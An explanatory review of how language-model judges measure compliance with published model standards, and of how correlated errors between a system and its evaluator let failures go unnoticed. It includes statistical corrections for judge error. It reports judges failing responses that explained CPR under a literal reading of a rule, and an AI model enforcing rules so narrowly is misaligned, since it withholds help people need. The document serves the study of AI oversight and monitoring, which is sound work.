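In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose that a company's models should, at minimum, follow its own published standard when its own model is the judge. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, keeping 20 for each statement. The judge then decided whether each response followed the statement. Anthropic's model passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

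These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Google, because its document was a 2022 list of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

A low score means that the document, the model and the judge are inconsistent with one another, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which is at fault. A high score is also hard to interpret, because a model may make the same mistakes when judging answers as when writing them.

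One of OpenAI's rules required models to try to prevent imminent physical harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had failed responses for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved the person. They conclude that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its spirit. One could equally say that the judges applied the rule correctly and the rule was bad. A judge that passed the CPR answers would have been relying on a guess about what OpenAI meant.

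### Three judges read the Model Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for weak points in the Model Spec by generating over 300,000 questions that force a choice between two values. In one, a manager wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Three language models then judged 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models against the complete Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% for o3.

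Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. That sounds respectable, but some of it is chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the kappa from Rhodes's study to several judges:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average pair of judges agreed on about 72% of responses. Judges flagged 40% of responses on average, and two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, of them. Kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42.

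Sonnet being stricter than the others explains only part of the disagreement. We can tell this from how its verdicts overlapped with o3's, which can be calculated from the published rates.

| | o3 flags | o3 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet flags | 1,278 | 1,127 |
| Sonnet passes | 497 | 2,098 |

Sonnet passed 497 responses that o3 flagged. This would not have happened if Sonnet had applied the same criteria as o3, only more strictly. Making Sonnet more lenient would bring the totals closer together but leave those 497 disagreements in place.

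In one case where the judges disagreed, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false, while Sonnet flagged it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. In another case, about how banks assess loans, o3 flagged the response for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, and Sonnet passed it as educational. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the Model Spec, not to carelessness.

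The way researchers combine the judges' verdicts can greatly change the result. Zhang and colleagues looked for questions on which all five OpenAI models failed, since these might reveal a fault in the Model Spec itself. Among the questions where the models' answers differed most, all five failed on 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, and on 49.4% when a flag from any one judge was enough.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so these judges would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations. They are also 2025 models.

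### When only the judge changes

Rhodes and Singer published a more recent test in *BMMS* in November 2026. Both work at Confidential Core AI, so they have a commercial interest in measuring compliance. They drew 397 rules from documents that included the Model Spec, Anthropic's equivalent and financial regulations. For each rule they wrote four prompts, the last of which pressed the model to break the rule.

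The judge labels each response as compliant, marginal or a violation, which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. A model's score is one minus the weighted average of these numbers, with a weight of 5 for rules that use words like "must" and 1.5 for rules that use "should". A model that always obeys one "must" rule and is always marginal on one "should" rule scores 1 − (1.5 × 0.5)/6.5, or about 0.88.

Rhodes and Singer used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge, then had Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 grade samples of the same stored responses, so that only the judge changed. On average, Gemini's scores were 0.04 higher than Opus's and GPT-5.4's were 0.10 lower. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the judges' highest and lowest scores were 0.216 apart.

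The two replacement judges ranked the models in the same order, which differed from Opus's only in swapping two models whose scores were 0.02 apart. A developer choosing between models can therefore put some trust in the ranking. But a safety specification usually needs an absolute answer, and that depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's own strict rules 35% of the time according to Opus, but 22.5% and 42.5% according to the other two. A customer who would tolerate at most 30% would accept the model under one judge and reject it under the other two.

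The judges agreed more often about better models, from 64% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 84% for the Claude models. Rhodes and Singer suggest that weaker models give more borderline responses. If so, scores for the best models of late 2026 may depend less on the judge, but most of the models they graded are much older. They had a person check which rules applied to AI systems but not whether the judges' verdicts were right, and three judges can agree on a ranking because they make the same mistakes.

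### A stable judge can still be wrong

A reliable instrument gives the same reading when someone repeats the measurement. A valid one measures what it is supposed to measure.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including the frontier models of the time, with reasoning switched off in those that had it. Each judge saw the same pairs of responses in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would choose the first response half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave almost identical verdicts when rerun, with a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1. Ranking the judges by repeatability alone would have put it first, even though it favoured one position in 69% of comparisons.

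Newer judges are generally less sensitive to the order of answers. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured one position in just over 50% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4 did so in 58%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest model tested and still changed 14.7% of those from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

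Swapping the order of two responses is an easy test because it should never change which one is better. Chen and colleagues added a test with small edits that should change the verdict. Their judges decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A typical claim was that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim broader, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. Other edits changed only formatting, tone or word order.

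A language model wrote the edits, and three people independently decided whether each one made the claim too strong. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if at least two of them confirmed that it had its intended effect. They had each language-model judge give a graded score, and set the judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the edits that mattered, changing its verdict on 56.1%. Judges reacted to broader claims more often than to more confident ones. They reacted to 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "all" for "some", but to only 21% of removed hedges.

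Some judges may have detected an edit but not treated it as large enough to change their verdict. Most of the seven were small, cheap models, and the test concerned scientific claims, not safety. The same weakness would still matter for a rule about medical advice. "This dose is usually safe" and "this dose is safe" differ by one word, and a judge that passed both would miss the violation the rule was meant to catch.

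### Vague standard or bad judge?

If two judges disagree, one may have misread a clear rule, or the rule may leave the case open. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares procedures for applying the same list of principles, such as giving a model the whole list or taking a majority vote across the principles. It argues that the procedures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the list doesn't settle how to weigh one principle against another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly measures a rule's ambiguity by how much the verdicts of "reasonable interpreters" vary.

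The word "reasonable" is essential because a careless judge also makes verdicts vary. Disagreement is therefore evidence of a vague rule only if separate evidence shows that the judges are competent.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to see what kind of disagreement a rule produces. They ask each reader whether a rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The answers combine into a number x, which is 1 for clearly permitted, 0 for clearly prohibited and 0.5 when the reader can't say either. Their example is a rule that students can't use AI for homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. If x̄ is the average over all readers, the disagreement about the case is

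d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

Suppose two of four readers are sure that the rule permits the quiz and two are sure that it prohibits it. Then x̄ is 0.5 and d is 1, the maximum. If none of the four can decide, x̄ and d are the same. To separate these situations, Dong and colleagues split d into two parts:

d = 4 × average of x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x.

The first part measures how undecided individual readers are, and the second measures how much readers differ from one another. Undecided readers give 1 + 0, which suggests that the rule never addressed the case. Readers who confidently disagree with each other give 0 + 1, which suggests that people understand the rule's words differently. However, the formula doesn't measure whether a confident reader was paying attention.

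Dong and colleagues also ran a version in which a language model played all the readers. In one domain, university speech rules, its scores correlated substantially with real people's disagreement. Asking a model directly to rate a rule's ambiguity did not work for rules written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. A developer who wants to find vague rules should therefore test them on cases instead of asking a judge how clear the wording is.

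Norman and colleagues compared older and newer judges on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, and MT-Bench, which records people's preferences. Kappa against the reference labels rose from 0.31 with GPT-4o to 0.61 with GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. A better model makes fewer mistakes where there is a right answer, but it can't do much about labels that reflect one person's taste. Most of the remaining disagreement on MT-Bench therefore probably doesn't come from incompetent judges.

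But kappa can exaggerate this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of human votes on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. At the one-third rate of chance agreement they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

Developers can often find the likely fault by combining tests of the judge with careful human readings of the same cases.

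| What testers find | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The judge changes its verdict when two responses swap places | The judge |
| Careful people agree with each other but not with the judge | The judge |
| The judges do well on clear cases, but on this one careful people disagree too | The standard is vague |
| Judges and people agree on a verdict that the authors reject, as with CPR | The standard doesn't express what its authors meant |
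| Every possible response breaks some rule | The standard contradicts itself |

Testers have to check a judge on each rule, because it can be good at applying one and poor at applying another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were fairly consistent with themselves, but how much they disagreed with each other depended on the criterion and the type of harm. The paper suggests that judges are better at assessing clear surface signals than behaviour that depends on context.

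If the rule causes the disagreement, its writers can revise it or tell judges how to interpret it. For example, OpenAI could state whether leaving out established science counts as a factual error, which would settle the home-school case. But better agreement after a revision doesn't show that the new verdicts are right, as Rhodes found with stricter instructions for sorting regulatory conditions.

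### Rules that no answer can satisfy

Sometimes a standard contradicts itself, and even a perfect judge can't apply it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched for such contradictions in the August 2026 version of the Model Spec. They divided it into 405 rules and grouped related ones with the same level of authority, since the Model Spec already settles conflicts between levels. Claude Opus 5 then had to describe a situation in which two rules applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the text resolved the conflict.

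It reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers upheld five. In one, a developer's program asks the model to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and will process the output automatically. One rule requires the model to follow such instructions without comment, but another requires it to point out false premises, so it breaks a rule whether or not it adds a correction.

Every possible response to this request breaks a rule, so a judge that fails any rule-breaking response will fail every model. A judge that prioritizes one of the rules will pass some models and fail others, but OpenAI never chose that priority. Two careful judges can therefore reach opposite verdicts without misreading anything, and adding judges or averaging their scores won't produce a correct verdict.

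Comparing models' behaviour won't reliably expose these contradictions either. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues point out that models may disagree because of how companies trained them, even where the rules are clear. The models may also all resolve a contradiction the same way, so no disagreement appears.

The study is also one of the few sources of evidence on how a model from the second half of 2026 reads a long standard. When the researchers gave Opus 5 the whole Model Spec and simply asked for contradictions, it reported 16, and the reviewers upheld none. It often found two passages in tension but missed a nearby exception that resolved the tension. Judging one response is easier than searching a whole document for contradictions, but a judge that misses such an exception will reject a response that the standard allows.

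## What happens when the evaluator and the system make the same mistakes?

Suppose a car meets 10,000 pedestrians and its driving network f fails to brake for 2% of them, or 200. The detector g also misses 2%. If g's misses are independent of f's failures, g misses about 4 of those 200 people and exposes the other 196 or so failures. If g misses the same 200 people, it exposes none, and the car's measured failure rate is zero.

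Most pairs of networks fall somewhere in between. Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Statisticians measure them with a correlation r, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If f and g both have a miss rate of m, the share of f's failures that g also misses is

m + r(1 − m).

| Correlation r | Failures g also misses | Failures g exposes | Measured failure rate |
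|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 196 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 176 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 102 | 98 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

Making both networks more accurate doesn't fix this. If each missed only one pedestrian in 1,000 and r stayed at 0.5, there would be far fewer failures, but g would still miss half of them.

### A vote among three judges

Developers often ask several language-model judges for a verdict and use the majority's answer. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, of cases, and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If the judges always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong in 10%, and a single judge would be just as accurate and cost less.

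A majority vote can even do worse than a single judge. Suppose three judges each err in 10 of 100 cases, and whenever one errs, exactly one other errs with it. The majority is then wrong in 15 cases. Now suppose instead that all three err together in 5 cases and each errs alone in 5 others. The majority is then wrong in only 5 cases. The correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.44 in both examples, so a developer can't tell from that number alone whether voting will help.

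Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, produced a similar effect with ten real judges. They altered reference labels so that a group of judges biased towards one answer position would be wrong together. As they altered more labels, the majority verdicts became less reliable, but the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so someone watching only the correlation would have thought the panel was improving.

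### Hundreds of models, the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

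Pairs of models matched more often if they came from the same developer or if both were accurate, even across developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Their measure also leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a judge would catch another model's mistake. It would be useless for yes-or-no verdicts, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

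Kim and colleagues also tested how shared mistakes affect grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. These judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and deflated the scores of more accurate ones. A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how this can happen. The judge is right on 80 questions and a weaker model on 60. On the 20 that the judge gets wrong, the weaker model is right on 5 and wrong on 15. The judge marks those 5 right answers as wrong. If the two models share a wrong answer on 60% of the other 15, the judge also marks 9 wrong answers as right, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. A perfect model would score only 80, because its answers would differ from the judge's on the 20 questions the judge gets wrong.

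*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of model similarity that adjusts for accuracy, because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Like kappa, the measure corrects for chance agreement, but it defines chance agreement as how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version of this measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top answer.

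Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After adjustment for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

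Goel and colleagues call a judge's tendency to score similar models higher "affinity bias", but it can arise without any preference for those models. A judge that marks a false statement as true will do so whichever model makes it. Models similar to the judge make more of the false statements it accepts, so they get higher scores. Using another company's model as the judge nominally avoids self-grading, but it may leave much of this problem in place.

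In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to one another. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study couldn't establish the cause of this trend.

### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Two models can fail together because they share a blind spot or because some cases are hard for any model. For example, if each of two models fails 60 of 100 hard questions and 5 of 100 easy ones, and their failures are independent within each group, they will fail together on about 36 questions. Someone who knew only that each model fails 65 of 200 would expect about 21 joint failures and might wrongly attribute the other 15 to similar training.

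Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*, test whether models fail together more often than question difficulty explains. For each pair of models, they estimate a question's difficulty from how many of the other models fail it. They then calculate how often the pair would fail together if difficulty were the only link, and compare this with the actual rate. Joint failures on easy questions count for more, since difficulty explains them less well. Among 18 models from six families, they found excess joint failures both within and between families. The more dependent a judge was on a model, the less reliable its approvals of that model's answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

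This test can't detect a blind spot that every model shares. If all 18 fail a question that people find easy, the test counts the question as hard.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoids that problem by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli then shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserved the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges' errors. Across 10,000 shuffles, the correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.06 and never reached the observed value of 0.39.

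A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into a number of "effective votes". For n judges it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.39 have about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/r, or 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Similarly, all four of Rhodes's models had wrongly called seven conditions checkable. "Wrong" here means that the judges disagreed with most people, and their reading of a disputed sentence may still be reasonable. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes.

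The panel also scored about the same as its best member on this task (72.0% against 71.8%), and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). But a developer needs labelled cases to find out which judge is best.

The system f and the evaluator g may make the same mistakes because some inputs are hard for both or because they were trained similarly. The cause matters to an engineer choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change how many failures go unnoticed. If both networks have trouble detecting pedestrians in the dark, g will miss f's failures at night even if the networks have nothing else in common.

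### A different kind of judge

One might expect a judge that works differently to make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They compared these models with three fast language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

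The decision models were far cheaper than the language models and often about as accurate, but the two kinds of judge made similar mistakes. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 50%. For the Decider, the rate was 87%, compared with 48% if the errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which a decision model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. This saved money, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the confidence cut-off was chosen in hindsight.

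Models with different designs may still have similar training. The Decider's developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data, and Jev's training data are not public. Some shared errors may also come from the written criteria. On most of the graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the people followed conventions that the criteria left out. If so, the criteria are partly at fault, and replacing the judges won't fix them.

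### Which changes make errors less alike?

Training on separate data, which Xie and colleagues recommend for specification networks, has some experimental support. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. Changing the architecture or the starting weights left the correlation of their errors at 0.71, while using separate training images reduced it to 0.58. By the formula above, the second network was also wrong on about 74% of the first one's errors when they shared training data and 62% when they did not. The improvement was modest, and the networks became slightly less accurate. Training them to make different errors could remove the correlation, but made them worse at the task.

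| Change | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different architecture | Correlation stays at 0.71 | Gottschalk and colleagues |
| Separate training data | Correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.58, accuracy from 91% to 90% | Gottschalk and colleagues |
| Different developer | Correlation of 0.42 between developers, 0.40 among Google's models | Hossain and colleagues |
| Five weaker judges added to six strong ones | Effective votes rise from 1.9 to 3.8, majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% | Hossain and colleagues |
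| People instead of models | 4.0–5.8 effective votes, against 2.2–2.5 | Kohli |

Choosing judges from different developers seems to help little among the strongest models. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Weaker models' errors were less correlated but more frequent. A majority vote of the three strong judges was 93.3% accurate, better than a mixed panel of eleven. On 300 safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%, but with so few pairs the difference could be luck.

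Weighting the votes doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Kuai and colleagues raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2% by giving less weight to dependent judges, but weighting by accuracy alone achieved 88.1%.

A shared specification can also cause shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, but used AI agents instead of programmers. The agents ran on models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. When 48 of their programs were tested on a million inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429 of them. The expected number was 115 if the failures were independent. Many programs had calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

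Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failed inputs from 387 for single programs to 131, largely because the other two programs could outvote one that had failed 10,469 times on its own. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because a majority of their members had made the same mistake.

For cars, a backup that uses a different type of sensor is more promising, because sensors fail for physical reasons. Direct sunlight can blind a camera without affecting a radar's distance measurements. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that defeat this kind of backup, such as software that delays or freezes the data before the car combines them. A calibration error can shift the positions of objects while every sensor appears to work. Gottschalk and colleagues found that giving networks different views of three-dimensional digits reduced correlation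 more than their other changes did, though not to zero. Those were toy sensors, so the result doesn't measure the correlation between cameras and radar on a road.

Showing that two detectors are independent enough also takes a lot of data. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Engineers could support the one-in-1,000 figures with about 3,700 encounters per detector, provided neither missed anyone. Testing the one-in-a-million figure directly would take about 3 million. But a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors would make joint misses 11 times as common, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that ruling out such small correlations takes about as much data as the direct test. In this example, showing that the correlation is below 0.001 would take nearly 4 million encounters.

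People probably share fewer errors with models than models share with one another, but the difference is smaller than in Kohli's figures. Those figures come from drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pooled answers, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The same pool of people also supplied the reference labels.

It also matters which cases human reviewers check. If they had reviewed only the 681 items on which Kohli's nine judges disagreed, they could have corrected 251 of the panel's 280 errors. They would not have seen the other 29, on which the judges were unanimous. To find errors of that kind, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree. Likewise, reviewing only the disagreements between a driving network and its evaluator would miss the errors they share. None of these studies measured how often the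 two miss the same people on real roads.

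## Can the evaluator's error be measured and bounded?

With enough human labels, developers can estimate how often a learned evaluator is wrong and correct its results accordingly, so the evaluator doesn't have to be accurate. But estimating its error rates often takes about as many labels as measuring the system directly would, and sometimes more, especially when violations are rare.

### Correcting the flagged share

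Suppose a chatbot has given 100,000 answers and a language-model judge flags 3% of them as harmful. The true share could be higher, because the judge misses some harmful answers, or lower, because it flags some harmless ones. Let v be the true share, s the judge's sensitivity and a its false-alarm rate, which is one minus its specificity. The flagged share q consists of the harmful answers that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

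q = sv + a(1 − v)

Solving for v gives

v = (q − a) / (s − a).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. If the judge catches 70% of harmful answers, the corrected result depends heavily on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Calculation | Corrected share of harmful answers |
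|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 / 0.69 | 2.9% |
| 2% | 0.01 / 0.68 | 1.5% |
| 3% | 0 / 0.67 | 0% |

The same 3% flag rate could therefore mean that one answer in 35 is harmful or that none are. Sensitivity matters much less here. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the corrected share of harmful answers would be 1.7% at 60% sensitivity and 1.3% at 80%.

To measure the false-alarm rate, people have to label harmless answers. If they label 500 and the judge flags 10 of those, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 3.2%. The corrected share could then be between zero and 3.2%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 12,000 harmless answers, and even then the corrected share could be between 1.1% and 1.8%.

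### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's net error directly instead of estimating two error rates. People label a random sample of n answers, and the judge grades those as well as N others that nobody labels. Let g(x) be 1 if the judge flags answer x and h(x) be 1 if people call it harmful. The estimate is

v̂ = (1/N) Σ g(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (h(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ)),

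where the first sum covers the unlabelled answers and the second covers the labelled ones. Suppose people label 2,000 answers and find 30 harmful (1.5%), while the judge flags 62 of the same answers (3.1%). The judge's flagged share is 1.6 points too high in the sample, so the developers subtract 1.6 points from its overall 3.0% and get 1.4%.

If the sample is random, this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. But a bad judge can make it less precise than the human labels alone, because every disagreement between g and h adds noise. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the judge disagrees with people on about 2.4% of answers, although only 1.5% are harmful. Statisticians therefore give the judge a weight λ:

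v̂ = average of h + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives essentially the unweighted estimate. The best value here is about 0.34, which gives 1.5% + 0.34 × (3.0% − 3.1%), or 1.47%. The labelled sample contained slightly more flagged answers than usual, so it probably also contained slightly more harmful ones, and the formula lowers the estimate to adjust for that.

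### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can save more than half of the human labels. They assume yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of human labels, and a method that is right on average. Under those assumptions, even unlimited judge verdicts make each human label worth at most

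1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ approaches this limit. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are acceptable. The limit is then two.

Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful, so 95% are acceptable. A judge that agrees with people at most 95% of the time makes at least 50 mistakes. The best such judge catches all 50 harmful answers but also flags 50 harmless ones, so half of its flags are wrong. In that case ρ² is 0.47, and each human label is equivalent to 1.9 labels without the judge. If the judge instead makes its 50 mistakes by missing every harmful answer, it never flags anything and is no help. If harmful answers become rarer and the judge's maximum agreement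 still equals the share of acceptable answers, the best-case value of each label approaches two without reaching it.

Dorner and colleagues were mainly thinking of new models that outperform their judges, but a judge for rare harms will usually meet their condition too. If 98.5% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, the limit applies unless the judge disagrees with people on fewer than 1.5% of answers. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot could at best cut the number of human labels needed to a quarter.

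Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings factor on real data. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, it stayed below two for all six chatbots.

They also show that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee an accurate score. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of a model's answers, its score for that model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable and the judge agrees with people 95% of the time. The judge will report 85% if its only mistakes are rejecting acceptable answers, and 95% if its only mistakes are accepting unacceptable ones. That agreement rate alone guarantees the right ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 10 points.

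### Spending labels on the judge or on the system

The table applies these formulas to the chatbot with 1.5% harmful answers. It shows how many human labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 randomly chosen ones, assuming judge verdicts are free and unlimited.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Label random answers and ignore the judge | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 3,300 |
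| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 1,650 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 770 |
| Sample flagged and unflagged answers separately | 440 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores what they show about how common harm is.

Sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately works best because the judge's verdicts then determine which answers people label. Flagged answers are 3% of the total but receive about 18% of the labels. Developers estimate the harmful share within each group and weight it by the group's size. In this example, 34% of flagged answers and 0.45% of unflagged ones are harmful, so the total is 0.03 × 34% + 0.97 × 0.45%, or about 1.5%. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply because people don't label a uniform random sample.

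In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method that groups answers by the evaluated model's stated confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of 8,000 questions correctly. When each group received labels in proportion to its size, 200 labels estimated this accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The models' stated confidence was often badly wrong, but this didn't bias the estimate because the confidence was used only to form the groups.

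Choi and colleagues also compared calibrating a judge with labelling random answers, for 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. Calibration needed fewer human labels for only six pairs on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images. These figures exclude the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate on. Calibration worked best when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly.

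Lee and colleagues reached a similar result for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both even when half of the answers are wrong, and about 98.6% when only 1.5% are wrong.

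### Reusing a calibration

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of harmful answers in the calibration set differs from the share in the chatbot's output, provided that the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both. This is an important advantage over unweighted prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge flags 3% of the chatbot's answers, and developers build a calibration set in which people flag 50% of the answers and the judge flags 36%. That method would add the 14-point difference to the 3% and estimate that 17% of the chatbot's answers are harmful. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 1.5%.

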